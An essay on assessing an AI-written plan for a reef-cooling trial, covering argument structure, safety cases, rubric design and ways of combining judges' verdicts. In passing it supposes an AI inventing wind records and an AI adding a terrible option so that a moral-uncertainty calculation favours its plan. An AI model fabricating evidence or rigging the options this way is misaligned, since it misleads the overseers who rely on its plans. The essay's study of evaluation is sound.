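In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1958) identified the parts of an argument by imagining such challenges. A speaker makes a *claim*, for example that Harry is a British subject. When asked for evidence, he offers *data*, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the challenger then asks why that makes Harry British, more facts about Harry won't help. The speaker needs a *warrant*, a general rule that permits the step, here that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin compares the two challenges to questions of fact and questions of law in court.

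The challenger may also doubt the warrant. Whatever supports the warrant is its *backing*. In Harry's case, the backing is the nationality law of the time. In another of Toulmin's examples, Petersen is a Swede and therefore almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The backing there would have to be figures on religion in Sweden rather than a statute. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) lists two more parts. A *qualifier*, such as "presumably", gives the strength of the conclusion, and a *rebuttal* is an exception that would block it, such as Harry's parents being foreign diplomats.

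*On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002) explains that Toulmin thought this layout was the same in every field, but that fields differed in which data, warrants and backing they accepted. For example, "probably" has the same force in a courtroom and a laboratory, but lawyers and physicists require different support before they use it.

This suits the reef plan, whose claims come from several fields. But the philosopher David Godden points out that it creates more than one standard, and he thinks this leads to a kind of relativism we should avoid. That isn't much of a worry for M, where nearly everyone accepts the same backing, but it is for E, because the welfare theorist and the consent theorist are both ethicists and back their warrants differently. An instruction to apply "the standard of ethics" would not settle their dispute, so the rubric has to specify Alice's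 standard.

### Safety cases

Engineers already write down arguments in much this way. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which reproduces Toulmin's scheme, lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that use them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes two ways to draw a safety case. Both start with a top claim, such as that the system is tolerably safe, and support it with increasingly detailed arguments and evidence. On the reef, the top claim would be that the trial may go ahead, with M, P, C and E below it.

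A good safety case also includes the known doubts about it, which engineers call *defeaters*. The people who built a system are badly placed to find these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore recommends appointing challengers, some from outside the company, to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. The fishing families would be good challengers because they may know, for example, that the wind usually turns in August and carries spray towards the nets.

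The same work suggests that experts could put probabilities on the lowest claims in the tree, which is a useful check on optimism. If they are 90 per cent sure of each of four claims the plan needs, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent when the claims are independent, and could be as low as 60 per cent when they are not. It is less clear what a probability for E would measure, since the company has appointed Alice to decide E.

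The evaluator should write the rubric before the people who want approval write the safety case, so that the rubric lists what any case for the trial would have to contain.

### A procedure, tried on the reef

A rubric of this kind takes seven steps.

1. Split the plan into claims.
2. Mark each claim as mathematical, empirical, conceptual or ethical.
3. Name the standard for each, including the backing it needs.
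4. Write criteria that a reader can check in the text.
5. Describe what a high, a middle and a low score look like.
6. Have two people score a sample of plans separately.
7. Revise the criteria on which they differ, and try again on new plans.

The first three steps give this table for the reef. C is of two kinds, as the two statisticians' disagreement showed.

| Claim | Kind | Data | Warrant | Backing |
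|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | mathematical | a proof in Lean | what several independent kernels accept follows from the theorem's assumptions | tests and inspections of the kernels |
| P | empirical | a month of cloud measurements | a model that fits the clouds for a month will fit them for the season | earlier seasons in which such a test gave the right answer |
| C | conceptual and empirical | 6 bad runs in 200 | the share of bad runs is the chance of a bad season | records of how often the winds in the runs occur |
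| E | ethical | the size of the risk and each town's answer | people may face a serious risk they have refused only if this protects others from a much greater harm | Alice's judgements about clear cases, such as the refused drug |

The warrant for E is Alice's. The AI's own argument used a different one, which weighed only expected benefit against expected harm.

For step 4, "the AI has specified readings that would refute the climate model" is a better criterion than "the climate model is right," because a reader can check the first by reading the plan but not the second.

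For steps 6 and 7, suppose Alice and an engineer from the company separately score 20 AI-written plans for trials over different reefs. Her first criterion on consent is that the plan respects it. They score eight plans differently. In all eight, the town council had voted for the trial and the boat owners had signed a petition against it. The engineer counts the vote as consent and Alice does not.

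To revise the criterion, Alice has to decide things she never needed to decide before. She settles on a vote of all adult residents, held after they have seen the estimated risk. She also defines a serious risk as a 1 per cent chance of losing half a season's catch, though she might have said 2 per cent on another day. The rubric therefore adds to her standard as well as recording it, and the towns should know which parts she made up while writing.

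Alice and the engineer test the new wording on 20 fresh plans, because Alice wrote it to fit the old ones, and they agree on 18. In the other two, the AI argues that the reef shelters a village from storm waves, so saving the coral would also protect people. The engineer thinks this prevents a "much greater harm", and Alice is unsure. They leave the phrase as it is and tell scorers to send such plans to Alice.

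The finished rubric has eight criteria. It also shows the first version of the consent criterion, which scorers no longer use.

| Claim | Criterion | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | The theorem matches the promise of half a degree | It covers the hottest week | It covers only the seasonal average, with a clear warning | It covers something else, with no warning |
| M | The theorem's assumptions can all hold at once | An example with realistic conditions for this reef | An example with unrealistic conditions | No example |
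| P | Measurements could refute the model | Readings that would refute it, and evidence that the instruments can detect them | Readings only | Neither |
| C | The count of runs supports a probability | Wind records for the conditions in the runs | An open assumption that the runs are typical | 6 in 200 becomes 3 per cent without comment |
| C | The risk has a range | A range that allows for different winds and for the number of runs | A range that allows only for the number of runs | A single figure |
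| E | The argument rests on a stated principle | A principle, and a reply to a case that counts against it | A principle only | No principle |
| E, first version | The plan respects the towns' consent | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
| E, revised | Every town at serious risk has accepted it | All have voted yes, or the trial protects other people from a much greater harm | A vote is still to come, with no spraying near the town until then | Spraying near a town that has not voted yes, with no such protection |
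| E | The towns would receive compensation | An amount, a deadline and a named payer | A promise that lacks one of these | No promise |

The company rejects a plan that gets a 0 on any criterion instead of adding up the scores, because a generous payment doesn't make up for a theorem about the wrong week. Someone also has to check the data separately, since a scorer who only reads the plan may give full marks to wind records that the AI invented.

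### Two rubrics in use

The closest published example to the reef rubric is in *Idea2Plan*, by Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025). They had an AI model extract the research idea and the research plan from each of 200 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had singled out in 2025. The model then turned each plan into yes-or-no questions in five sections, covering the introduction, earlier literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. Other models wrote their own plans from the idea alone, and each plan's score was the share of questions it satisfied.

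One of the papers was about whether jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety training, produce answers that are any good. The rubric for this paper includes whether the plan defines a measure of how useful the answers are and whether it deals with possible misuse of the tests.

People could apply such questions fairly consistently. Two annotators graded 30 plans separately and agreed on 88.4 per cent of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.768, implying that they would have agreed on half the answers by chance. A third annotator settled the remaining disagreements. All the AI models that Huang and colleagues tried as judges were too lenient. When they disagreed with the people about a question, they more often passed a plan that the people had failed than failed one that the people had passed.

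A rubric can contain bad questions even when judges agree on the answers. Huang and colleagues wanted only questions that any reasonable plan would have to satisfy, but they derived each set from a single paper. One question about jailbreaks was whether the plan would analyse how the damage varies with task difficulty. GPT-5 had offered an optional test of whether jailbreaks do more harm to multi-step reasoning, and the judge model marked this as a no. A sensible researcher might leave that analysis out. Eight experts rated how well the rubrics covered the essentials, and the average was at least 4 out of 5 in every section, but a rubric that covers the essentials can also include unnecessary questions.

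Yes-or-no questions also give plans credit for merely mentioning a topic. Huang and colleagues worried that this would favor longer plans, and found that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did score higher when allowed to write more, though GPT-5 stayed ahead. In the reef example, one vague sentence about compensation would earn a yes, so the rubric has a middle score.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for German law, a field that already has a written form for its arguments. Law students learn to solve a case in four steps: identify the legal rule to examine, define its elements, match each element to the facts, and state the result. This is close to Toulmin's scheme, with the facts as data, the rule as warrant and the statute as backing. A fluent answer can hide a gap in the third step, *subsumption*, because a student can recite a rule and state a result without showing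 that the facts fit.

The rubric has ten dimensions. Seven follow the four steps and carry 90 of the 100 points. These include whether the answer reaches the right result, finds all the issues, and subsumes the facts properly. The other three cover organisation, terminology and formalities. Scoring each dimension separately reveals faults that a single mark would hide. Some answers by the strongest models ran to more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for subsumption and for depth on the difficult points. Other answers reached the right result through faulty subsumption, or the wrong result despite sound subsumption.

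Nagl and colleagues warn against using the rubric for other legal systems, including other code-based ones. This is an example of field-dependence, which also applies to the reef. An ethicist could not adapt the German rubric for E just by replacing "statute" with "principle", because lawyers can look up which statute is in force and ethicists have no equivalent way to check a principle.

### When a model settles the meaning of a word

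Alice and the engineer found the problem with "consent" because they disagreed. If the company had given the first version of the criterion to an AI model, the model might have counted the council's vote as consent every time and written a confident explanation, and nobody would have noticed that there was a choice to make.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) name this problem in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a word has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one without the discussion people would normally have to decide. They describe an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that. Detailed rubrics can have the same fault. OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints"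 and "valid justification", which people with different political views understand differently.

People also decide what ambiguous words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model differs in three ways: it applies its reading to far more cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and it usually has no equivalent of a court's published reasons and appeals. These differences depend on how a company uses the model. In the reef example, giving the towns a right to appeal to Alice would remove most of the third difference.

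A word is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings, as "consent" did before Alice chose a vote as its meaning. A word is *vague* if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries, like "much greater harm". Alice can remove ambiguity by defining a word, but a vague word will still have borderline cases however carefully she defines it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work by He and others in which a panel of judge models applied rules that Anthropic had written to guide its AI. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85 per cent of the scenarios. He and colleagues propose tightening such rules until the disagreement goes away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement partly reflects reasonable moral differences. They would worry more if all the models agreed, because people might then mistake one reading for the only one. Both groups are partly right.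 The company needs a reading because it has to approve or reject the trial, but a named person should choose that reading and the towns should be able to see the choice.

One remedy comes from content moderation. The model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same rule, and if its verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the rules. For the reef, the paraphrases might be "the towns have agreed to the trial", "the residents accept the risk" and "no town objects". A plan with a council vote and a petition would probably pass the first and fail the last. The method can't catch a word that the model reads the same way in every paraphrase, so the two human scorers are still needed.

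Another suggestion is to give the model cases that have already been judged, instead of a definition, and ask which one the new case resembles more. Once Alice has decided on the two storm-wave plans, she could attach her verdicts to the rubric. They would convey what she means by "much greater harm" better than a longer definition would, though a scorer would still have to judge which similarities matter.

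### When the rubric lacks a criterion

A scorer can follow a rubric perfectly and still pass a bad plan if the rubric is missing a criterion that the plan would fail. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) start from this problem and ask how well AI can find the criteria. Their tasks come from *due diligence*, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company buys another firm or signs a large contract. For each task, experienced practitioners had written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. They gave the AI system the instructions and the documents, but not the rubric.

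It searched the documents in several ways. One process went through the contracts clause by clause, another followed each person or company across documents, and another started from stated facts and checked whether the analysis dealt with them. For each of four tasks that Karkehabadi and colleagues had set aside for testing, the searches produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria. On average, the candidates included equivalents of 87.6 per cent of the experts' criteria.

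A rubric with 400 criteria is impractical, so the system also ranked them. Its top 60 covered only 34.9 per cent of the experts' criteria, while a different 60, chosen with the experts' rubric in view, covered 87.6 per cent, as much as the whole list. The system had therefore generated most of the criteria it needed but ranked many of them too low.

The ranking method explains much of this. It favoured candidates that resembled many others, so the top of the list tended to repeat itself, and an important requirement that came up only once could rank low. A better method may do much more. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were only four test tasks and the AI model that generated the criteria also decided which ones matched, with no human check. People can also easily overlook a requirement that comes up only once. A committee drawing up the reef rubric that heard a dozen suggestions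 about cooling might drop the only one about who counts the fish.

Karkehabadi and colleagues found that each new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5. This suggests that Alice should reread the reef plan from different starting points instead of looking harder at the same four claims. She could go through it number by number, then town by town, and then ask what would happen if every claim were true.

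That last question shows a serious gap in the rubric. Suppose the spraying cools the water by half a degree in the hottest week, the model fits the clouds, the risk really is 3 per cent and every town has voted yes. The coral could still die, because half a degree may not be enough to save it, and nobody has claimed that it is. The plan needs a fifth claim, B (biology), that half a degree of cooling will keep most of the coral alive. A plan could score 2 on the criterion for B if it has evidence from the coral species on this reef, 1 if it has evidence only from similar species elsewhere, and 0 if it has none. Without this criterion, a plan could earn full marks on the other eight and put five towns at risk, yet fail to save the coral.

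A philosopher or a mathematician might have missed this, but a reef biologist would probably have asked about it first. Karkehabadi and colleagues closely examined one development task and found that about a fifth of the requirements the system still missed depended on knowledge that wasn't in the documents.

### Detailed rubrics and overall judgement

An alternative to a rubric is *holistic* judgement, in which Alice or someone she has trained reads the whole plan and gives it one mark. An experienced reader may notice that a plan is bad before she can say which criterion it fails, and she can give weight to a problem that nobody foresaw. A rubric lets the towns see why a plan failed and dispute the reason. It also stops the scorer from overlooking a missing vote because a proof is impressive.

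The evidence that a more detailed standard brings scorers closer together is weak. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers mark each of 45 solutions on the ten dimensions without seeing each other's marks. On average, the highest and lowest totals for the same solution were 23.9 points apart out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. On the 18-point scale that German law schools use, the average gap was 5.2 points. Nagl and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked beginners' exams and the average gap was 6.47 points.

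The comparison is less favourable to the rubric than it looks, because the gap between the highest and lowest mark grows with the number of graders. If marks follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the gap of 5.2 points among the three graders with the ten-part rubric corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the gap of 6.47 among the other 23 to only about 1.7. So the graders with the rubric probably disagreed more. But their cases were harder, and some of the solutions came from AI models. A fair test would have the same people mark the same answers both ways, which Nagl and colleagues did not do.

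Detail can also make agreement harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people sometimes cooperate because a shared phrase is open to interpretation, as when diplomats draft a clause that both sides can sign. The company and the towns may all have supported "fair compensation" while imagining different sums. Once the rubric requires an amount, they will have to argue about it. When a trial could cost people a season's income, it is better to have that argument before the spraying, though the trial may then not happen.

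It makes sense to use both methods and compare the results. LMCA's raters similarly give an overall score as well as six narrower ones. Alice could read a sample of plans and write down a yes or no for each, with a reason, before she looks at the plan's scores. If she rejects a plan that passed on every criterion, the rubric may be missing one. For example, she may have noticed that the company's own staff would decide whether a catch was bad enough for compensation, in which case the rubric needs a criterion about who makes such decisions.

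Sometimes she won't be able to give a reason for her verdict. The company will then have to choose between the verdict and her written standard, which is the only version the towns have been able to read.

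## Combining conflicting verdicts and deciding

If Alice rejects a plan that meets every criterion in her rubric, the company may wish it had asked more than one person. It could keep her and add Ben, a mathematician, a physicist and a statistician, but it would need a way to turn several verdicts into one decision. Foundations that fund research face the same task, because their panels often include scholars from fields with very different ideas of good work.

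### How grant panels cope

Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, studied twelve panels that awarded fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. They held 66 interviews with 49 panel members, usually within days of the final meeting, and another 15 with the officials and chairs who ran the panels. They asked which proposals members had liked or disliked and how the panel had settled its disputes.

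The members' standards differed in two main ways. Some wanted a proposal to test hypotheses and reach general conclusions, while others wanted close attention to the details of particular cases. They also disagreed about whether a scholar's politics, identity or wish to solve a social problem should count in favour of a project. Eleven of the 21 social scientists valued hypothesis testing combined with purely intellectual aims, but none of the 14 humanists did.

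Even so, nearly all the members thought that their panel had been fair and had found the best proposals. They tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own field rather than by a common standard. An anthropologist rated a political scientist's project highly, although she would have wanted more fieldwork from another anthropologist. Members who felt unable to apply a field's standards often kept quiet. One political scientist said, "I tend to shut up on the history ones."

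These interviews are good evidence of what panel members consider fair, but much weaker evidence that the panels chose the best research, because the members were assessing their own choices.

The practice broke down three times, each time because the members disagreed about whose standard applied. In one case, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a literary scholar. One of the three normally deferred to specialists, but thought this applicant was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". The official in charge had to call a vote, which panels usually avoid, and then spent lunch calming the theorist down.

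Another dispute concerned a geographer who had promised to "measure" a change. An economist expected numbers and found no method for getting them, but a historian took the word to mean a qualitative assessment. The panel funded the project without reaching a consensus, and the historian believed the proposal would have failed if he or she hadn't "thrown a fit". In the third case, a political scientist rejected a proposal as ideological, while others saw its political commitment as a strength. The chair asked two more members to read it, and when they disliked it too, its main supporter gave way.

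The reef plan would always cause this kind of trouble. The panel could leave M to the mathematician, but a statistician and a climate modeller might both claim authority over C. No discipline has a standard for deciding whether M, P, C and E together justify spraying. Specialists who stay out of each other's fields could also miss claim B, that half a degree of cooling would save the coral, because each would assume someone else was checking it.

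### Average, minimum and product

Suppose the company has the right specialists score each claim between 0 and 1, and the scores are M 0.95, P 0.90, C 0.80 and E 0.20. A biologist has already accepted B, so the company can leave it out. The plan's overall score depends heavily on how the company combines these four scores.

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.71 | Strength on one claim makes up for weakness on another |
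| Minimum | 0.20 | The plan is only as good as its weakest claim |
| Product | 0.14 | The plan needs every claim, and the scores are independent probabilities |

The average would be right for qualities that people are willing to trade off, such as cost and speed. It is wrong for the reef plan, which needs every claim to hold, because the average would still be 0.66 if E fell to zero.

The product is more useful because it estimates the probability that all four claims are true. But the claims are not independent, since C relies on runs of the model that P supports. The company can account for this by asking each specialist to assume that the earlier claims are true. If the statistician's 0.80 is the probability of C given M and P, and the ethicists' 0.20 is the probability of E given the other three, multiplying the scores is correct.

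Without that instruction, the probability that all four claims hold could be anywhere from zero to 0.20. The minimum score is therefore the highest possible probability, although using it looks cautious. It also depends only on the weakest claim, so a plan that scored 0.20 on all four would tie with this one.

All this assumes that the scores are probabilities. An ethicist who gives a score of 20 per cent may mean that she is 20 per cent confident the risk is permissible, or that the AI's argument deserves 20 marks out of 100. Multiplying marks has no clear meaning, and it would lower a plan's overall score merely because the plan was split into more claims.

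A simpler approach is the veto in Alice's rubric, which rejects a plan that fails even one criterion. A veto is right for a claim essential to the plan, but wrong for a criterion such as clear writing.

Vetoes can also block sound plans. If five specialists each wrongly reject one sound claim in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only 59 per cent of sound plans will pass. Requiring a second specialist to confirm each rejection would raise this to 95 per cent. But if each specialist also misses one unsound claim in ten, the rule would let through 19 per cent of unsound claims instead of 10.

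### When each claim wins and the plan loses

The company might prefer a panel whose members all vote on everything. Suppose nobody disputes M or C, and three judges vote on P and E. Each judge accepts the plan only if he or she accepts both claims.

| Judge | P: the model fits the clouds | E: the risk is permissible | The plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | accept |
| Eli | yes | no | reject |
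| Farah | no | yes | reject |
| Majority | yes | yes | reject |

The panel is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. It accepts both claims by two votes to one, then rejects the plan that follows from them by the same margin. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. The problem first came up in discussions of courts, where two of three judges may find that a contract was valid and two that the defendant broke it, yet only one finds the defendant liable.

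A group that votes on each reason for a decision separately can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each proposition passes two to one, and together they support the purchase, but all three workers oppose it because each rejects a different proposition.

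List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of consistent views that the judges might hold.
- It gives every judge the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, and decides each one only from the judges' verdicts on that proposition.

No such rule can guarantee that the group will take a position on every proposition, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its positions. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging two separate claims and their combination.

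The three judges show why. Two of them support P, two support E, and two support the proposition that P and E are not both true. A rule that meets the conditions must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. The panel contradicts itself if it accepts them all, and also if it rejects them all, because it then rejects P and rejects E while holding that both are true.

A panel has to give something up, and List and Pettit go through the options. One is to hope that the judges' views line up. If an odd number of judges can be placed in a row so that the supporters of each proposition are all at one end or the other, the majority always agrees with the middle judge and the result is consistent. This might happen if every dispute came down to how cautious the judges are, but there is little reason to expect it when one dispute is about clouds and another about consent.

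The panel could also let one judge make the final decision, perhaps only when the votes conflict and with a right of appeal. This gives Alice a deciding role again, but with much less power than she had as the sole evaluator.

Another option is to require a larger majority. If the panel votes on *k* propositions and accepts each only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges support it, the accepted propositions will never contradict each other. For P, E and the plan, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. With all five claims and the plan, a panel of twelve would need eleven votes. List and Pettit warn that groups that require this much agreement usually can't get anything done.

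The most practical options are to vote on the claims and let the result decide the plan, or to vote only on the plan. Voting on the claims gives the towns reasons they can dispute and lets the company give the physicist more say over P. But Dana, Eli and Farah would then approve a plan that two of them reject. Eli might also vote against P, even though he believes it, to block the plan.

List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgements, which don't show how doubtful the panel is. If a two-to-one vote meant that a claim had a two-thirds chance of being true, two independent claims that each passed by that margin would have only a 44 per cent chance of both being true. A panel could therefore reasonably treat two narrow wins as a warning rather than as approval.

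### Uncertainty between moral theories

A single judge may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose Dana is 60 per cent confident in the welfare theory, which weighs good against harm, and 40 per cent confident in the consent theory, which forbids serious risks that people have refused. The company can spray the whole reef, run a smaller trial that avoids the waters near the two unwilling towns, or do nothing.

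Dana could follow the theory she finds most likely, which would mean spraying the whole reef. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why many philosophers find this approach reckless. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that a kind of animal has no moral importance might be able to help a person very slightly by doing those animals massive harm. Following the likelier theory would mean harming them and ignoring a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible.

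The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. Dana scores each option under each theory, weights each score by her confidence in that theory, and chooses the option with the highest total.

| Option | Welfare theory (60%) | Consent theory (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray the whole reef | 10 | −20 | −2 |
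| Run the smaller trial | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller trial wins. It loses little under the welfare theory and avoids a grave wrong under the consent theory.

The −20 is hard to justify, and the result depends on it. If it were −2, the whole reef would score 5.2 and win, and the ranking changes at −3. Neither theory provides a way to convert a breach of consent into units of welfare. The welfare theory gives the breach no weight of its own, and the consent theory doesn't measure it in welfare. Many moral theories don't use numbers at all. A Kantian can say that murder and lying are both wrong without thinking that murder is ten times as wrong. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness? (2018)* therefore defends the method only when every theory measures choiceworthiness and the measurements are comparable.

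One repair is to give every theory the same range by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. The whole reef then gets 1 under the welfare theory and 0 under the consent theory, or 0.6 overall. The smaller trial gets 0.8 and 1, or 0.88 overall, so it still scores higher.

Now suppose the AI adds a fourth option, spraying in secret and paying no compensation. Nobody would choose it, and under the consent theory it is ten times as bad as spraying openly near towns that have refused. The secret option scores 0 under that theory, and open spraying rises from 0 to 0.9. The whole reef now scores 0.96 overall and beats the smaller trial, although neither option has changed. An AI that chooses the options could therefore change the result by adding a terrible one.

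A more sophisticated version equalises the spread of each theory's scores across all possible options, not just those being considered. This prevents that trick, but it requires weighting the infinitely many possible options, and according to the encyclopedia there may be no principled way to choose the weights.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests asking instead how much Dana would want this option if the theory were true. Her answers would all be on one scale because they would measure her own desires. This could work well for a person making a private choice. On a panel, Eli's desires would give a different scale, and the company would have to decide whose scale to use.

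### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that needs less comparison between theories. Dana imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, here 60 for welfare and 40 for consent. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote.

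If the largest group always won, the welfare delegates would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore favour giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the consent delegates threaten to vote for doing nothing. The welfare delegates then face a 60 per cent chance of an outcome they value at 10 and a 40 per cent chance of one they value at 0, which gives an expected value of 6. They value the smaller trial at 8, so they should accept it. The consent delegates should accept it too, because it removes a 60 per cent chance that the company will override the towns.

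An advantage of this result is that nobody had to convert consent into welfare to reach it. But the result depends on the threat. If the consent delegates were going to vote for the smaller trial anyway, the lottery would be worth 9.2 to the welfare delegates, so they would refuse the deal. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that they have not specified every rule of the parliament, and different rules can produce different decisions.

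People can sometimes avoid choosing between moral theories by dividing their resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The company could split a conservation budget like this, but it can't split a decision about whether to respect a town's refusal.

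All these methods also need a figure for confidence in each theory, and arguments about the origins of moral beliefs can change that figure. Dale and Saad (2024) favour a parliamentary approach to deciding which values AI systems should follow. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, they point out that such arguments can matter even if they are unsound. If Dana is only half convinced by Singer's claim that evolution explains away some moral intuitions, she might still reduce her confidence in theories that rely on them, and those theories would then get fewer delegates.

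She may also be unsure which method to use, and unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this regress defeats the whole project, while others think it is still better to take some uncertainties into account than none. One proof shows that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing methods eventually agree on the best option. A company with a summer deadline will probably have to choose a method and state which one it used. The most useful result from the reef example may be that the smaller trial won under several methods.

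### Many judges who make the same mistakes

Adding judges should help when they are all answering the same question. If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement will seem to be stronger evidence than it is.

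AI judges are especially likely to share mistakes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with similar training may all prefer long answers or a certain style. Averaging their scores or taking a majority vote then helps little, and can make the shared mistake worse.

A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their scores is then as accurate as the average of

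*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them would be worth more than two, so the company would do better to look for one judge who makes different mistakes.

CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, is designed to separate quality from shared bias without using any correct answers. It takes many judges' scores for many items and finds which judges' scores tend to rise and fall together. It then separates links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges. The version for numerical scores normally treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores reflect that factor. Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent compared with other ways of combining scores.

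CARE usually assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality, and its results depend heavily on whether that is true. Radharapu and colleagues found that AI judges often used utilitarian reasoning about moral dilemmas. If every model on the reef panel had that tendency, CARE could mistake it for quality and give the most weight to the most utilitarian judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people when the assumption may fail. That is sensible for facts, but for E the company would have to decide whether Alice or Ben should rate the items.

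People share mistakes too. Three ethicists who studied under the same professor may provide little more evidence than one, so the company should ask about shared training before it counts their votes.

### Keeping the disagreement on record

Combining scores can also remove information that the panel needs. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that AI developers do this routinely. When data labellers disagree, a majority vote removes the minority's opinion and an average weakens it. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic, and others that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. In such cases, the outvoted labellers may be the ones who know the language best.

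They argue that disagreement is valuable on factual questions as well as political and moral ones. For claim C, suppose four modellers put the risk to the catch at 3 per cent and a boat owner puts it at 15. The majority's answer is 3 and the average is 5.4. The company could not learn from either number that the boat owner was thinking of the August wind, which the modellers could check.

Fazelpour and Fleisher think only disagreements relevant to the task deserve this treatment. They recommend considering who hears whose opinion, and having people exchange reasons as well as verdicts. The reef panel could ask its members to score the plan separately, then discuss their reasons and score it again. It should keep both sets of scores. If members move their scores closer together, as some philosophers recommend for equally reliable people who disagree, the second set alone would make the panel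 look more united than its evidence justifies.

This is a strong case for recording disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether the company should spray. Courts issue a binding decision and also publish the dissenting opinions. A reef panel could do the same, and when the catch figures came in, people could check whether the majority or the dissenters had judged the risk better.

### How sure the panel needs to be

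A panel that agrees on the probability that a plan is sound still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to accept the plan. It could pass an unsound plan (a *false acceptance*) or turn down a sound one (a *false rejection*). The right threshold depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the plan is sound, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. If the panel accepts the plan, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it rejects the plan, the expected cost is *pR*. Accepting is better when

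(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*,

which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting an unsound plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the panel should accept any plan that is more likely than not to be sound. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold rises to a 90% probability that the plan is sound, and at 99 times as bad it rises to 99%. Particle physicists' five-sigma rule likewise reflects a belief that announcing a false discovery is much worse than waiting for more data.

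The reef plan's probability of 0.14 is far too low on any of these terms. It would pass only if rejecting a sound plan were more than six times as bad as accepting an unsound one. Even if everyone became certain of E, the probability that the other three claims were all true would be only 0.68. If the company considered a false acceptance twice as bad as a false rejection, its threshold would be 0.67 and it would go ahead. If the towns considered a false acceptance nine times as bad, they would refuse, even though they agreed with the company on every probability.

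The formula also treats all unsound plans as equally bad. If M is false, the company may have wasted money on spraying that barely cools the water. If E is false, it has wronged two towns. When the harms differ this much, the panel should multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its harm and add the results, instead of using a single figure for *A*.

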